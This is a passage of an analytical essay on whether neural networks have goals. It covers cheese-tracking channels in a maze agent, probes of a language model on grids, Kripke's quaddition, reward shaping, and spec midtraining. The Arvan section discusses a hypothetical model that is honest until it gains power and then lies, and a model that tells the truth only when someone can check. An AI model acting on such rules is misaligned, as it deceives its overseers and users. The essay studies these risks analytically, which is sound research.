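To test whether these channels affected behaviour by tracking the cheese, the researchers ran the network on a second maze and copied the 11 channels' activations into its run on the first. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, copying from a maze with different walls but the same cheese location should make no difference, while copying from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese had moved. In 200 mazes, the copied activations changed the most likely move at the fork 40% of the time when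 the cheese locations differed and 11% of the time when they matched.

The contrast was weaker across all the squares of a maze. The probabilities of the mouse's moves changed by an average of 1.26% when the cheese in the second maze was in a random place and 0.88% when it was in the same place as in the first, so most of the effect appeared even without a change of location. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. The chosen channels, unlike the random ones, do seem to carry the cheese's location, but they also carry something else that affects the mouse.

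The most striking experiment changed one number out of 32,768. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, and the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best near the route to the corner. To measure it, they removed the cheese and took the probabilities π that the mouse would make each correct move *a* from each square *s* on the direct path to a target *t* steps away. The score is their geometric mean:

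(π(*a*₀ | *s*₀) × … × π(*a*ₜ₋₁ | *s*ₜ₋₁))^(1/*t*).

In 13 × 13 mazes, the average score over all target squares was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These edits gave only partial control, since a mouse that made the correct move with probability 0.695 at every step would have less than a 3% chance of completing a ten-step path without a wrong move. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways that the researchers had not found.

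### Information and use

These experiments supply two kinds of evidence about content, which Chalmers connects with two families of theories. Referential theories tend to rely on information principles, which tie a state's content to the upstream conditions in the world that it correlates with. Use principles are prominent in conceptual-role theories and tie content to the downstream processing and behaviour that the state drives. Chalmers thinks that information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that use handles abstract concepts better but often leaves the content indeterminate.

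Researchers usually look for information in a network by probing. They record its activations in many situations and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict some fact about the situation from the activations alone. Picking out the cheese channels by eye was an informal version of this. To study how the network uses the information, researchers intervene by changing the activations and seeing what else changes.

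A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information it finds. If a building's heating runs on a timer, a thermometer on the wall shows the temperature but has no effect on the heating. The image of the maze contains the cheese's location, so a good enough classifier could find it in any layer that hasn't discarded it. Two states can also carry the same information but have different uses. In an earlier online post with the same title as the paper, Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) reported that channels 55 and 42 both follow the cheese, but that raising an activation in channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze.

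Interventions can fill this gap. Chalmers gives the example of a network trained to play the board game Othello. Researchers trained probes to decode which squares held black or white pieces, then altered the network's activations so that a square decoded as black would decode as white. The network then chose moves that suited a white piece there.

But an intervention can work through a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, the summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an agent that had to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order before reaching a gem. In a maze without locks, where the keys were useless, it still went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Probes could decode its current target from one layer with 99.3% accuracy. Adding 4.8 to every activation in another layer made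 the agent go for the green key first 94% of the time. The first layer had separate channels that detected the blue key, the red key and the gem, but later layers used the same channels for every target, at different levels of activation. The addition probably worked because activations in these channels normally rise as the agent collects things, so higher values resemble those from a later stage of the game. Many of the edits to single channels needed values far outside the normal range, so they show less about how the network normally works than about what it can be made to do.

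The copied channels in the maze study are better evidence in this respect than the +5.5 edit, because the network itself had produced the copied values, though not together with the rest of the first maze's activations.

### A representation or a trigger?

An intervention can show that a state causes behaviour, but many causes of behaviour aren't about anything. Ward contrasts directive representations with triggers, which reliably bring about one specific behaviour. For example, a nerve cell in the spine can make a muscle contract only by firing and releasing a chemical at the muscle, and calling this a command to contract explains nothing more. But a state in a monkey's premotor cortex can lead the monkey to grasp an object with different fingers, from different starting positions, and when the object is slippery or awkwardly shaped. Describing that state as being about grasping lets us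 explain why the monkey keeps succeeding when it has to move differently.

Ward concludes that a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and that contribution is decouplable from any particular behaviour. A contribution is specific, roughly, if small changes in the state produce small changes in the outcome. This rules out the brain activity that keeps people balanced while they throw a ball, which helps them throw but isn't about throwing. A contribution is decouplable if the state could bring about the outcome through different behaviours, even if it has always worked through the same one so far.

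Her test applies to the cheese channels as follows:

1. The state must shape what the system does. The state here is a pattern of activation with its peak at a certain place, and copying in a pattern with a different peak often changed the mouse's move.
2. It must contribute to an outcome. The obvious candidate is the mouse's arrival at the place that the peak marks.
3. The contribution must be specific. Moving the peak tends to move the destination, but only coarsely, since a channel has 256 positions for a maze of up to 625 squares. It is also less reliable far from the route to the corner.
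4. The state must be decouplable from particular behaviours. While the peak stays in one place, the mouse goes up, left or right depending on where it is and where the walls are. A trigger would make "right" more likely at every square.

So the channels meet the first three conditions, though there is some doubt about the third. Whether they meet the fourth depends on what counts as a different behaviour. Ward considers the objection that a nerve cell would also have many ways of contracting a muscle if we counted the chemical release at each junction separately. She suggests that the purpose of the explanation, or the part of the system that uses the state, might settle how finely to divide behaviours. The objection matters little for the mouse, because going up and then left is a different route from going right on any sensible way of counting.

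A more serious difficulty is that a belief about the cheese would pass the same test. Suppose a treasure hunter has a map with a cross marking the treasure. If somebody moves the cross, the hunter will take whatever route leads to the new spot. The cross meets all four conditions, but it only describes where the treasure is, and the goal of finding it belongs to the hunter. Ward allows a state to be both descriptive and directive, so this is no objection to her account of representation, but it does show that her test can distinguish representations from triggers without distinguishing goals from beliefs.

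A reader of Turner and colleagues' post asked why they described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese was. One co-author replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" meant whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a target that tracks the cheese, and that any motivation must ultimately consist of operations that aren't themselves motivational. That is a reasonable view of the network as a whole, but it leaves open whether channel 55 contributes the target or only the target's location.

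The results tend to suggest that the network represents where the cheese is, rather than how strongly it favours cheese. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting it as the mouse moved around made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese, and often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the image. Adding it had no effect. Adding it should have made the mouse pursue cheese more often if the vector encoded how strongly the network favoured cheese, but would have added no new information if it encoded the presence of cheese at a certain place. When the researchers copied in channel activations from a maze with the cheese far from the corner, the mouse ignored the place those activations marked, so something else must also affect whether the mouse goes there.

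A more direct test would be to train a mouse to approach cheese when the maze has a green border and avoid it when the border is red. If the channels marked the cheese's location in the same way under both borders, they would be descriptive, and the goal would lie in whatever switched between approach and avoidance. In the original mazes the cheese was always something to reach, so the network did not need separate states to represent where the cheese was and to direct the mouse to it. A single state could have done both, as the honeybee's dance does on Millikan's account.

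### What the channels mean on each account

For a referential theorist, the channels are most plausibly about cheese. The case for this reading is stronger than for the coin in CoinRun, because the cheese moved within the 5 × 5 region during training. A state that followed the cheese therefore carried different information from one that marked the corner, and was more useful for the last few steps to the reward. If the channels are about cheese, then on both informational and function-based theories a peak at an empty square misrepresents where the cheese is, and a mouse that goes there has not reached its goal.

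A procedural theorist would look at what the network does with the peak. The routine is something like "go to the marked place, unless it is too far from the corner", and the mouse completes it by arriving there, whether or not it finds any cheese. The network never needed a test for success, because the game ended the maze as soon as the mouse touched the cheese.

Under the conceptual-role account, the channels have less content than the word "cheese" suggests. They link a patch of the image to a choice of route, but nothing in the network links that patch to food or hunger, so "attractive spot" might describe their content better. Channels 55 and 42 would also differ in content, because later layers use them differently.

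All three verdicts concern the channels, but the mouse may have had more than one goal. Mini and colleagues describe the network as pursuing several goals depending on the context, including one for the cheese and one for the corner. They also computed a "top-right vector" from the difference between a maze with an open path to the extreme top right and the original maze. Adding it made the mouse more likely to head for the corner. Adding this vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects, which suggests that the network handles the cheese and the corner at least partly separately.

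The evidence for a corner goal is weaker than the evidence about cheese. Subtracting the top-right vector did not make the mouse less likely to go to the corner, and the researchers identified no channels that represent the corner. The vector might only strengthen a tendency to go up and right. Chalmers makes a similar point about a language model feature that researchers labelled "sycophancy". The feature is active when the model flatters people, but flattering people doesn't require having the concept of flattery. Ward's test would help here too. If adding the vector made the mouse go down or left whenever the only route to the corner required it, "go to the corner" would be a better description than "tend to go up and right".

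A single goal, "get cheese that is near the corner", also fits every training maze. It would explain why the mouse passes up distant cheese, but not why it sometimes fetches distant cheese. Two goals don't explain everything either, because in some mazes the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. Turner and colleagues admitted that they had at first dismissed such mazes as exceptions because they expected to find two goals.

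Which description is correct matters to the designers. If the mouse has a cheese goal and a corner goal, training produced the intended goal and a competing one that they need to weaken. If it has a single goal about cheese near the corner, training produced only something similar to the intended goal, and there may be no separate cheese goal to keep.

### A language model on a grid

More recent work has gathered both kinds of evidence about language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text grid with symbols for the walls, the agent and a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and from open spaces to dense mazes. Unlike the mouse, the model was given its goal in words, through a prompt that told it to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible.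 It reasoned in writing before choosing each move.

The model made more mistakes on larger and denser grids, but reflecting or rotating a grid made no significant difference. Objects that looked like goals distracted it. When the researchers included a key but no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

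They then trained probes on the model's activations to reconstruct the grid. A probe with a hidden layer identified the contents of about 70% of squares, but a linear probe identified only 39.1%, so the model's encoding of the grid doesn't seem to be linear. The better probe found 83–99% of goal squares, depending on grid size, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. The square it rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on the largest grids. The reconstruction was 75% accurate before the model reasoned and 60% accurate afterwards.

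These reconstructed grids can help distinguish a mistaken belief from a failure to pursue the goal. A move that is bad on the real grid may still be good on the grid as the model represents it. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed grid, and so were 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real one. Some of these matches must be coincidences, because there are only four possible moves. The model's moves were also optimal more often on the real grid, at about 87% averaged over the grid sizes, so the probe's grid is at best an imprecise copy of whatever the model acted on.

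Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves. It had to output all ten at once so that it couldn't build a route from its own earlier answers. After the model had reasoned, the probe got the next move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before reasoning and 25% for random guessing. It got the first five moves all right at most 7.3% of the time, using activations from before the reasoning, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Reasoning seems to make the next move easier to decode but the longer plan harder.

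The interventions were much less successful. Arghal and colleagues paired grids that differed in the position of the goal or the agent and required different moves. Then they copied activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at the layer and text position where the probes had worked well. Copying every layer at once did change the move, but that is close to giving the model the other grid. The information may be spread over so many layers that changing one has no effect, or the model may not use the copy of it that the probes read.

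Even a successful single-layer edit would not have shown that the model represents the square as a goal, because the probe was trained to detect the square's position, and a model told to avoid the square would need the same information. To find the state that makes the square a target, researchers could keep the grid the same, change the instruction from "reach" to "avoid", and look for what changes inside the model. Chalmers notes that probing applies naturally to belief-like states but doesn't obviously extend to goals, partly because training a probe requires independent knowledge of the right answers. Researchers who instruct a model at least know what goal they asked for, but when a network learns a goal from rewards, they are still trying to find out what that goal is.

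The researchers also chose the labels. The cheese in the mazes was a small yellow patch, so a probe for cheese and a probe for yellow patches would have given the same answers in every maze that Mini and colleagues used. The edit to channel 55 doesn't distinguish between them, since it put neither cheese nor anything yellow at the target. A maze with a yellow gem and some white cheese would separate these two goals. But researchers have to think of an alternative before they can build a maze to test it, and any set of mazes will leave some alternatives untested.

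## Addition or "quaddition": how many goals fit the same training

More mazes would rule out more alternatives but never all of them, because any finite record fits endlessly many rules. Suppose a shop has used the same calculator for years without ever entering a number above 56. All its answers were correct sums. They also fit a rule that Saul Kripke called "quaddition" in a 1982 book about Ludwig Wittgenstein:

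*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

The shop's records fit both a calculator that adds and one that "quadds", but if somebody now enters 68 + 57, the first will show 125 and the second will show 5.

Kripke's example was a person who has never added numbers above a certain size. A sceptic asks what makes it true that this person has always meant addition by "plus" rather than quaddition, a challenge that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) discusses at length. The sceptic lets the person remember everything they ever did and know everything about their own mind. If they still can't cite a fact that singles out addition, the sceptic concludes that there is no such fact. Citing an instruction such as "count the two piles together" doesn't help, because the person's past counting also fits a rule that agrees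 with counting for small piles and departs from it for large ones.

Nelson Goodman had already posed a similar puzzle about colours. An object is "grue" if it is green before some date and blue afterwards. Until that date, every green emerald fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue", but the second implies that emeralds will be blue afterwards. Goodman's puzzle is about prediction, while Kripke's is about what somebody means, and both apply to a trained network. We can ask what the network will do in situations that training never included, and which of the things it does there would count as reaching its goal.

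### Why dispositions don't seem to settle it

An obvious reply to Kripke's sceptic is that meaning depends on what people would answer, as well as on what they have answered. The calculator's circuits already determine what it would show for 68 + 57, even if nobody ever enters the sum. The sceptic raises three problems for this reply.

Dispositions are finite too, because some numbers are so long that a person would die before reading them. We can redefine quaddition to differ from addition only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn answered that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, though it would decay long before it got there. In the same way, a person might be disposed to add numbers they will never reach. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass would still be the same kind of object on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person who could handle such numbers might need a brain the size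 of the universe.

People are also disposed to make mistakes. Somebody who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. If their dispositions determine what they mean, they mean some function other than addition, and 28 is correct. In 2020, Jared Warren proposed counting only stable dispositions in normal conditions, when the person is sober, rested and clear-headed. The encyclopedia entry replies that somebody who gives the sum in these conditions might still mean one of infinitely many other functions and be miscalculating it. It is hard to see how to exclude all of those functions without stipulating that the person means addition.

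Finally, a disposition concerns what somebody *will* answer, but if they mean addition, it seems they *should* answer 125. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning has this normative side.

Boghossian pointed out that these problems affect both conceptual-role theories and causal or informational ones. They also affect the procedural account. If the procedure is a set of instructions, the instructions need interpreting, and if it is a mechanism, we still have to say which of its outputs are malfunctions. A process that rewarded only sums of numbers below 57 would have rewarded quaddition just as much as addition, which is a problem for function-based theorists who say that the calculator has the function of adding.

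Some of these problems should worry designers less than others. A network with fixed weights has a definite response to every input it can receive, even if nobody knows what that response is, and inputs too long to fit in the universe are not a safety problem. Goodman's question about what the system will do next is the urgent one. Kripke's question about which rule the system was following matters again when somebody wants to call one of its responses a mistake.

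### An argument that alignment is impossible

The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks that puzzles of this kind make reliable alignment impossible. Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article in Scientific American, argues roughly as follows:

1. A large language model can meet an unlimited variety of situations, and researchers can observe it in only a few of them. This is true of research on its inner workings as well as on its behaviour.
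2. Whatever they observe, infinitely many functions fit it. "Tell humans the truth" fits the same evidence as "tell humans the truth until I gain power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, then lie".
3. Researchers therefore can't establish which function the model has learned until it misbehaves, when it may be too late.

In a longer academic version, Arvan adds that misaligned functions always vastly outnumber aligned ones, and that misalignment is therefore always far more probable. The date in the example has now passed, but a later date would work just as well.

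The premise about observation is partly right, because no model has controlled humanity, so no test has shown what one would do in that position. Simulated control may not be a good substitute. But engineers can sometimes inspect a system's mechanism as well as sample its behaviour. A calculator that quadds needs something that compares each number with 57, and an engineer could search the circuit for it. Inspection is harder, though not impossible, in a network with billions of weights, where the comparison might be spread so widely that nobody could recognise it.

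Arvan's second premise is true of everything, not only of AI systems. Teachers mark a few hundred sums and then trust the pupil with the rest, although those sums do not rule out quaddition. If failing to rule out such alternatives made reliable inference impossible, it would also undermine Arvan's own remedy, which is to treat AI systems as we treat people, with policing and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. Deterrence works only if people go on responding to penalties, but every law-abiding citizen's record also fits the rule "Obey the law until next January, then ignore all penalties".

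This reply shows that finite evidence can be good enough, but not that our evidence about language models is. People have similar brains and upbringings, and teachers can rely on long experience of how pupils apply what they are taught to new cases. Designers have much less experience of how models behave when they gain new abilities, and that experience may not carry over to the next model.

The weakest step in Arvan's argument is the one from the number of rules to their probabilities. Suppose we give a 90% probability to a model's always telling the truth and divide the other 10% among infinitely many dates on which it might start to lie: 5% for the first date, 2.5% for the next, 1.25% for the one after that, and so on. Infinitely many rules end in lies, but their combined probability is only 10%. If the first date passes without a lie, the probability of the honest rule rises to 0.90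 / 0.95, or about 94.7%. These numbers are invented, but counting rules gives us no reason to prefer Arvan's distribution to this one.

Researchers have long argued about such inferences, partly in response to the online essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. One contributor asked readers to find the mistake in an argument that begins with a finite set of points in a line. Infinitely many wiggly curves pass through those points, but most curve-fitting methods will draw something close to the line. Neural networks have similar tendencies, called inductive biases, which come from their architecture and training algorithm.

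However, a bias towards simple functions doesn't necessarily favour the intended one. To start lying on a particular date, a model would need to keep track of the date and treat it as relevant to honesty, which nothing in training encouraged. "Tell the truth when somebody can check" is much easier to learn. It depends on information that models often have, and if raters can't recognise some falsehoods, it may earn more reward than plain honesty. Arvan's example combines an arbitrary date with a sensible condition, gaining power, and the condition is the worrying part.

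### Some contents are more natural than others

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), David Lewis defended the naive answer to Kripke's sceptic, which is that somebody who adds goes on in the same way when the numbers get big, whereas somebody who quadds does something different. On this view, people mean addition because nothing in them corresponds to an intention to treat large numbers differently. This requires cases of adding to really be more alike than cases of quadding. Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, and that a more natural one is more eligible to be what a thought is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that "quadding is worse by a disjunction", and green is more eligible than grue for a similar reason.

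Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness could apply both to properties such as green and to mathematical functions such as addition. Other critics object that we know what we mean without comparing how natural the candidate meanings are. This objection hardly matters for a network, since nobody expects a network to have special authority about its own goals.

A more serious problem for designers is that a property can be natural for a network but not for people. The maze agents that found yellow lines using a single colour channel had learned a simple rule that few people would have thought of. Even if everybody agreed on which properties are natural, Lewis's proposal would only exclude goals like "coins until January, then walls". It wouldn't help much in choosing between the coin and the wall in CoinRun, which are about equally natural.

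### Correction that continues

Kripke, answering on Wittgenstein's behalf, gave up looking for a fact about the individual that would settle whether they mean addition. Instead, we say that somebody means addition when their answers agree with ours often enough and their mistakes look like ordinary mistakes. Saying this is useful because it helps us decide whom to rely on, such as a grocer adding up the price of five apples. Critics reply that this answer may be incoherent, because it implies that there are no facts about whether anybody follows a rule, yet seems to require such facts about the rule for saying "this person means addition".

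Whatever its philosophical merits, the answer highlights a real difference between people and models. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, point out that a community goes on correcting its members, whereas a benchmark is an unchanging record of judgements about a fixed set of cases. They add that we can learn from the community's practice which answers are correct, but not what ability produces them.

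Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, give an example of such correction from American football. Early players found they could link arms in a V around the ball carrier and charge down the field. No rule forbade this "flying wedge", but it was dangerous and made games dull, so the sport's rule-makers banned it. The rules had never mentioned skill or flair, though these were part of the point of playing. Badea and Artus conclude that no rule contains the criteria for its own application, so designers can't make a goal safe just by adding prohibitions. They would rather have machines learn the values behind the rules, partly from examples. But examples are also finite, so Kripke's gap remains.

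They also argue that our exposure to unwanted interpretations grows with a machine's causal power. That argument supports Arvan's main worry better than the infinite list of functions does. A sport can survive a season of flying wedges, and a grocer who quadds will soon lose customers. But correction is much less useful if nobody can reverse the first serious departure.

### Transformers and longer sums

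Barman and colleagues tested how far transformers, the type of network behind most language models, extend a rule beyond their training. They fine-tuned several small ones on 50,000 sums each, then tested them on longer numbers, counting an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

| Model and method | Longest numbers in training | Same lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
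| Lucie-7B, ordinary text | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary text | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, ordinary text | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, extra information about each number | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, marked digit columns | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

The sharp drop just beyond the training range doesn't show that the networks had learned quaddition. A quadder follows a definite rule for large numbers, whereas these networks may just have been failing. Even a perfect record on thousand-digit sums wouldn't solve Kripke's puzzle, because it would also fit a version of quaddition that differs from addition only on longer sums. The results are better evidence about Goodman's question of how a learner will extend its examples to new cases.

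These results show how much inductive bias matters. Marking the columns, which indicated which digits lined up but not how to carry, raised accuracy on the longest sums from 0% to 34%. Better internal information wasn't enough by itself. In Llama-3.2-1B, a probe could read the last digit of the sum from the network's activations 12.7% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 84.8% of the time after training with the extra information, but accuracy still collapsed on longer numbers.

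They ran similar tests on a simple form of quantification, asking whether all the numbers in a sequence are positive. Telling Llama-3.1-70B in the prompt to assume they are until a counterexample appears helped with short and moderate sequences, but its accuracy still collapsed on long ones. The researchers also trained small transformers from scratch on sequences of up to 40 numbers. Training them to write after each number whether all the numbers so far were positive, and not just the final answer, moved the collapse to longer sequences but didn't remove it.

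In one test relevant to a procedural account, models received a recursive rule for addition and had to write down every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but wrote a correct set of steps for only 24 of those. For 55900 + 40560, it wrote a zero for every digit of the answer, and its recorded steps led to 100000. It then gave the correct answer, 96460. Across all lengths, only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its own recorded steps. The model generally didn't produce its answers by the procedure it wrote down, so the success test a system reports to its designers may not be the one it uses.

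None of these models was among the strongest of 2026, and the Qwen models ran with extended reasoning switched off. The figures therefore show how these networks generalised, not the limit of what networks can learn.

### Three rewards on a short track

For goals expressed as rewards, we can say exactly which ambiguities matter. Imagine a track with three squares and a coin on the third. On square 1 the agent can move forward or wait. On square 2 it can move forward or back. The run ends when it reaches the coin. The discount is 0.9, so a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it arrives one step later. Consider three reward functions:

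- The plain reward gives 10 for reaching the coin and nothing else.
- The shaped reward adds a bonus of 0.9Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) for each move from square *s* to square *s*′, as in the earlier example of the robot and the ball. If Φ is 5 on square 2 and 0 elsewhere, the agent gets 4.5 for moving from 1 to 2, −5 for moving back, and 10 − 5 = 5 for reaching the coin.
- The waiting reward is the plain reward plus 0.5 for each step the agent waits on square 1.

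The table gives the value of each choice if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. For example, moving forward from square 1 is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 with the plain reward and 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 with the shaped one.

| Choice | Plain | Shaped | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square 1: forward | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Square 1: wait | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| Square 2: forward | 10.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
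| Square 2: back | 8.1 | 3.1 | 8.1 |

Always going forward is the best policy for all three. The shaped reward preserves this policy because its bonuses cancel. Arriving at a square adds 0.9Φ for that square, and leaving it subtracts Φ one step later, which is also worth 0.9Φ after discounting. The total bonus over a run is therefore −Φ of the starting square, whatever the agent does. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the general theorem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Apart from rescaling the reward, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment. If the designers gave the 4.5 for reaching square 2 but subtracted nothing for leaving it, moving back and forth forever would be worth 4.5 / (1 − 0.81), or about 23.7, while going straight to the coin would be worth only 13.5.

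The waiting reward gives the same best policy only because the track is short. If the coin is eight moves away, going to it is worth 10 × 0.9⁷, or about 4.8. Waiting forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5, so an agent that maximises the waiting reward never leaves the first square. An agent that maximises the plain or shaped reward still goes to the coin.

### A planner and its goal

These calculations assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants. An observer who doesn't know this faces a worse ambiguity, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe in terms of two unknowns. One is the reward function *R*, and the other is the planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all of the agent's biases. The observer knows only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*). If π is "always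 go forward" on the short track, at least four pairs fit:

- a good planner with a reward for reaching the coin
- a planner that goes forward whatever the reward is, with a reward of zero
- a short-sighted planner that considers only the next step, with a reward of 1 for each forward move
- a planner that always makes the worst choice, with a *penalty* for reaching the coin

For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy. If the observer then tries to act on the agent's behalf, the result will be at least half as bad as the worst possible outcome when judged by some reward function that fits the evidence.

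A preference for simplicity does not favour the sensible pair of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description of it. Any pair generates the policy with little extra code, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. A pair whose planner follows the policy whatever the reward is hardly more complex than the policy, so it is close to the minimum. The sensible pair contains more information, because it separates the agent's preferences from its mistakes. The pair with the opposite reward is about as complex as the sensible one, since it only adds two minus signs. These results depend on the programming language, and a contrived language could make the sensible pair the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely.

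This matters for interpretationism, the view that a system's beliefs and goals are whatever the best interpretation of it as a rational agent says they are. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett held versions of this view, and Lewis built on Davidson's, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis*. Interpretationists have always required more of the best interpretation than being the simplest one that fits the behaviour. That standard alone would allow interpretations on which the agent has no goal or the reverse of its apparent one. Under Davidson's principle of charity, we interpret others as mostly rational and mostly right, which rules out interpreting an agent as a planner that always makes the worst choice. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, charity is a normative assumption, which observations can't supply.

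de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, shows how much such assumptions can achieve. If Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. Knowing that Ben hates anchovies makes the mistake more likely. We can also infer some values from others. Somebody who wants to stay healthy will probably not want a scorpion in the bedroom, even if they have never met one.

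These inferences are reliable for people because we know how people think, but we know much less about how networks go wrong. Charity suggests that the key-gathering agent is a sensible planner with an odd goal, but its behavior fits an odd planner with the intended goal just as well. Lewis's version of charity also doesn't let us read a network's goal from a single component, such as a cheese channel. The blog post *Lewis on magnetism* points out that Lewis didn't believe in an inner language whose terms needed interpretation.

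With a network, however, researchers have more evidence than the policy alone. Suppose they could give the agent on the track more foresight. If it already had a good planner and a reward for the coin, it would behave as before. If it had been short-sighted, with a reward of 1 for each forward move, it would now go back and forth between the first two squares, because that is worth about 5.3 and going straight to the end is worth 1.9. Both combinations of planner and reward fit the original behaviour, but they imply different behaviour once the system plans better. Interpretationists can use such evidence if they count what altered versions of the system would do.

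### One goal in two notations

Abel and Ho treat a reward function as syntax whose meaning is the preferences it expresses among policies. By this standard, the plain and shaped rewards differ only in syntax. Shaping changes every policy's total from a given starting square by the same amount, so it preserves the whole ranking of policies, not just which one is best. If two rewards yield the same preferences in every environment, they express the same goal, and it doesn't matter which one a network has learned.

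The plain and waiting rewards have the same best policy on the short track, but they rank the other policies differently. Starting from square 1, an agent that waits forever and one that goes back and forth between the first two squares both earn nothing with the plain reward. With the waiting reward, the agent that waits earns 5 and the other still earns nothing. The two goals therefore differ even on the training track, but an agent that always makes its best choice never shows the difference.

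Whether such an ambiguity matters depends on what people want to do with the system. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell by working out all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies. The paper also compares the ambiguity left by a data source with the ambiguity acceptable for a given use. Somebody who will only ever use the short track doesn't need to know whether the agent has the plain or the waiting goal, but somebody who plans to lengthen the track does.

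Abel and Ho's standard also applies to goals like quaddition. "Coins until January, then walls" is a different goal from "coins" because the two rank policies differently after January. The usual kind of reward function depends only on the current situation, so it can't express the first goal unless the situation includes the date. An agent that can't access the date or count the days couldn't pursue that goal either.

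The standard is less helpful for determining what a goal refers to, since it gives the water agent and the XYZ agent the same goal. The ranking is still enough to predict what either agent will do.

But researchers can rarely observe the whole ranking. They mostly see an agent's top choice in the situations it encounters, so they have to create situations where that choice is unavailable. On the short track, they could remove the coin. An agent with the waiting goal would then stay on square 1, while an agent with the plain goal would have no reason to prefer one square to another. But a network that had never encountered an empty track might run forward out of habit, in which case they couldn't tell which goal it had.

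## Two language models given different reasons for the same preferences

When pupils might draw the wrong rule from a few examples, a teacher can also explain the reason for the rule. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried this with two language models, giving each a different explanation of the same examples before training both on them. The models then expressed different values on subjects that the examples did not cover.

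### Cream cheese for two different reasons

Some AI companies publish a long specification, or spec, of how their models should behave, which OpenAI calls a Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. Developers usually fine-tune a model on conversations in which an assistant behaves as the spec requires. Li and colleagues added an earlier stage, called midtraining. They generated a large and varied set of documents discussing the spec and trained the model to predict their text, just as it had learned to predict ordinary text.

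In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues used conversations that expressed preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Somebody could have these preferences because they value cheap and widely available things, because they value things associated with America, or without having any wider views at all. Li and colleagues wrote one spec that based the preferences on affordability and another that based them on American culture. They midtrained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, on documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations.

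The models were tested on subjects kept out of training. The affordability model consistently preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion. The America model took more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions.

The documents only describe an AI's preferences, so something else has to make the model adopt them. In the LessWrong discussion of *model spec midtraining*, one of the researchers explained that midtraining gives the model no information that it is Llama. It learns this afterwards, when fine-tuning teaches it to act as an assistant. Its knowledge of the AI described in the documents can then start to guide what it says about itself.

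### What the cheese conversations added

Documents that explain the appeal of cheap things might make a model favour cheap things even without training on cheese preferences. Li and colleagues therefore trained control models on the same documents, followed by general conversations that expressed no cheese preferences. These controls showed the intended values less often than the models trained on both the documents and the cheese preferences.

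Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models. They measured how much the documents and the cheese conversations achieved together beyond what each achieved alone. If *T* is the strength of a value, this interaction is

*T*(both) − *T*(cheese only) − *T*(documents only) + *T*(neither).

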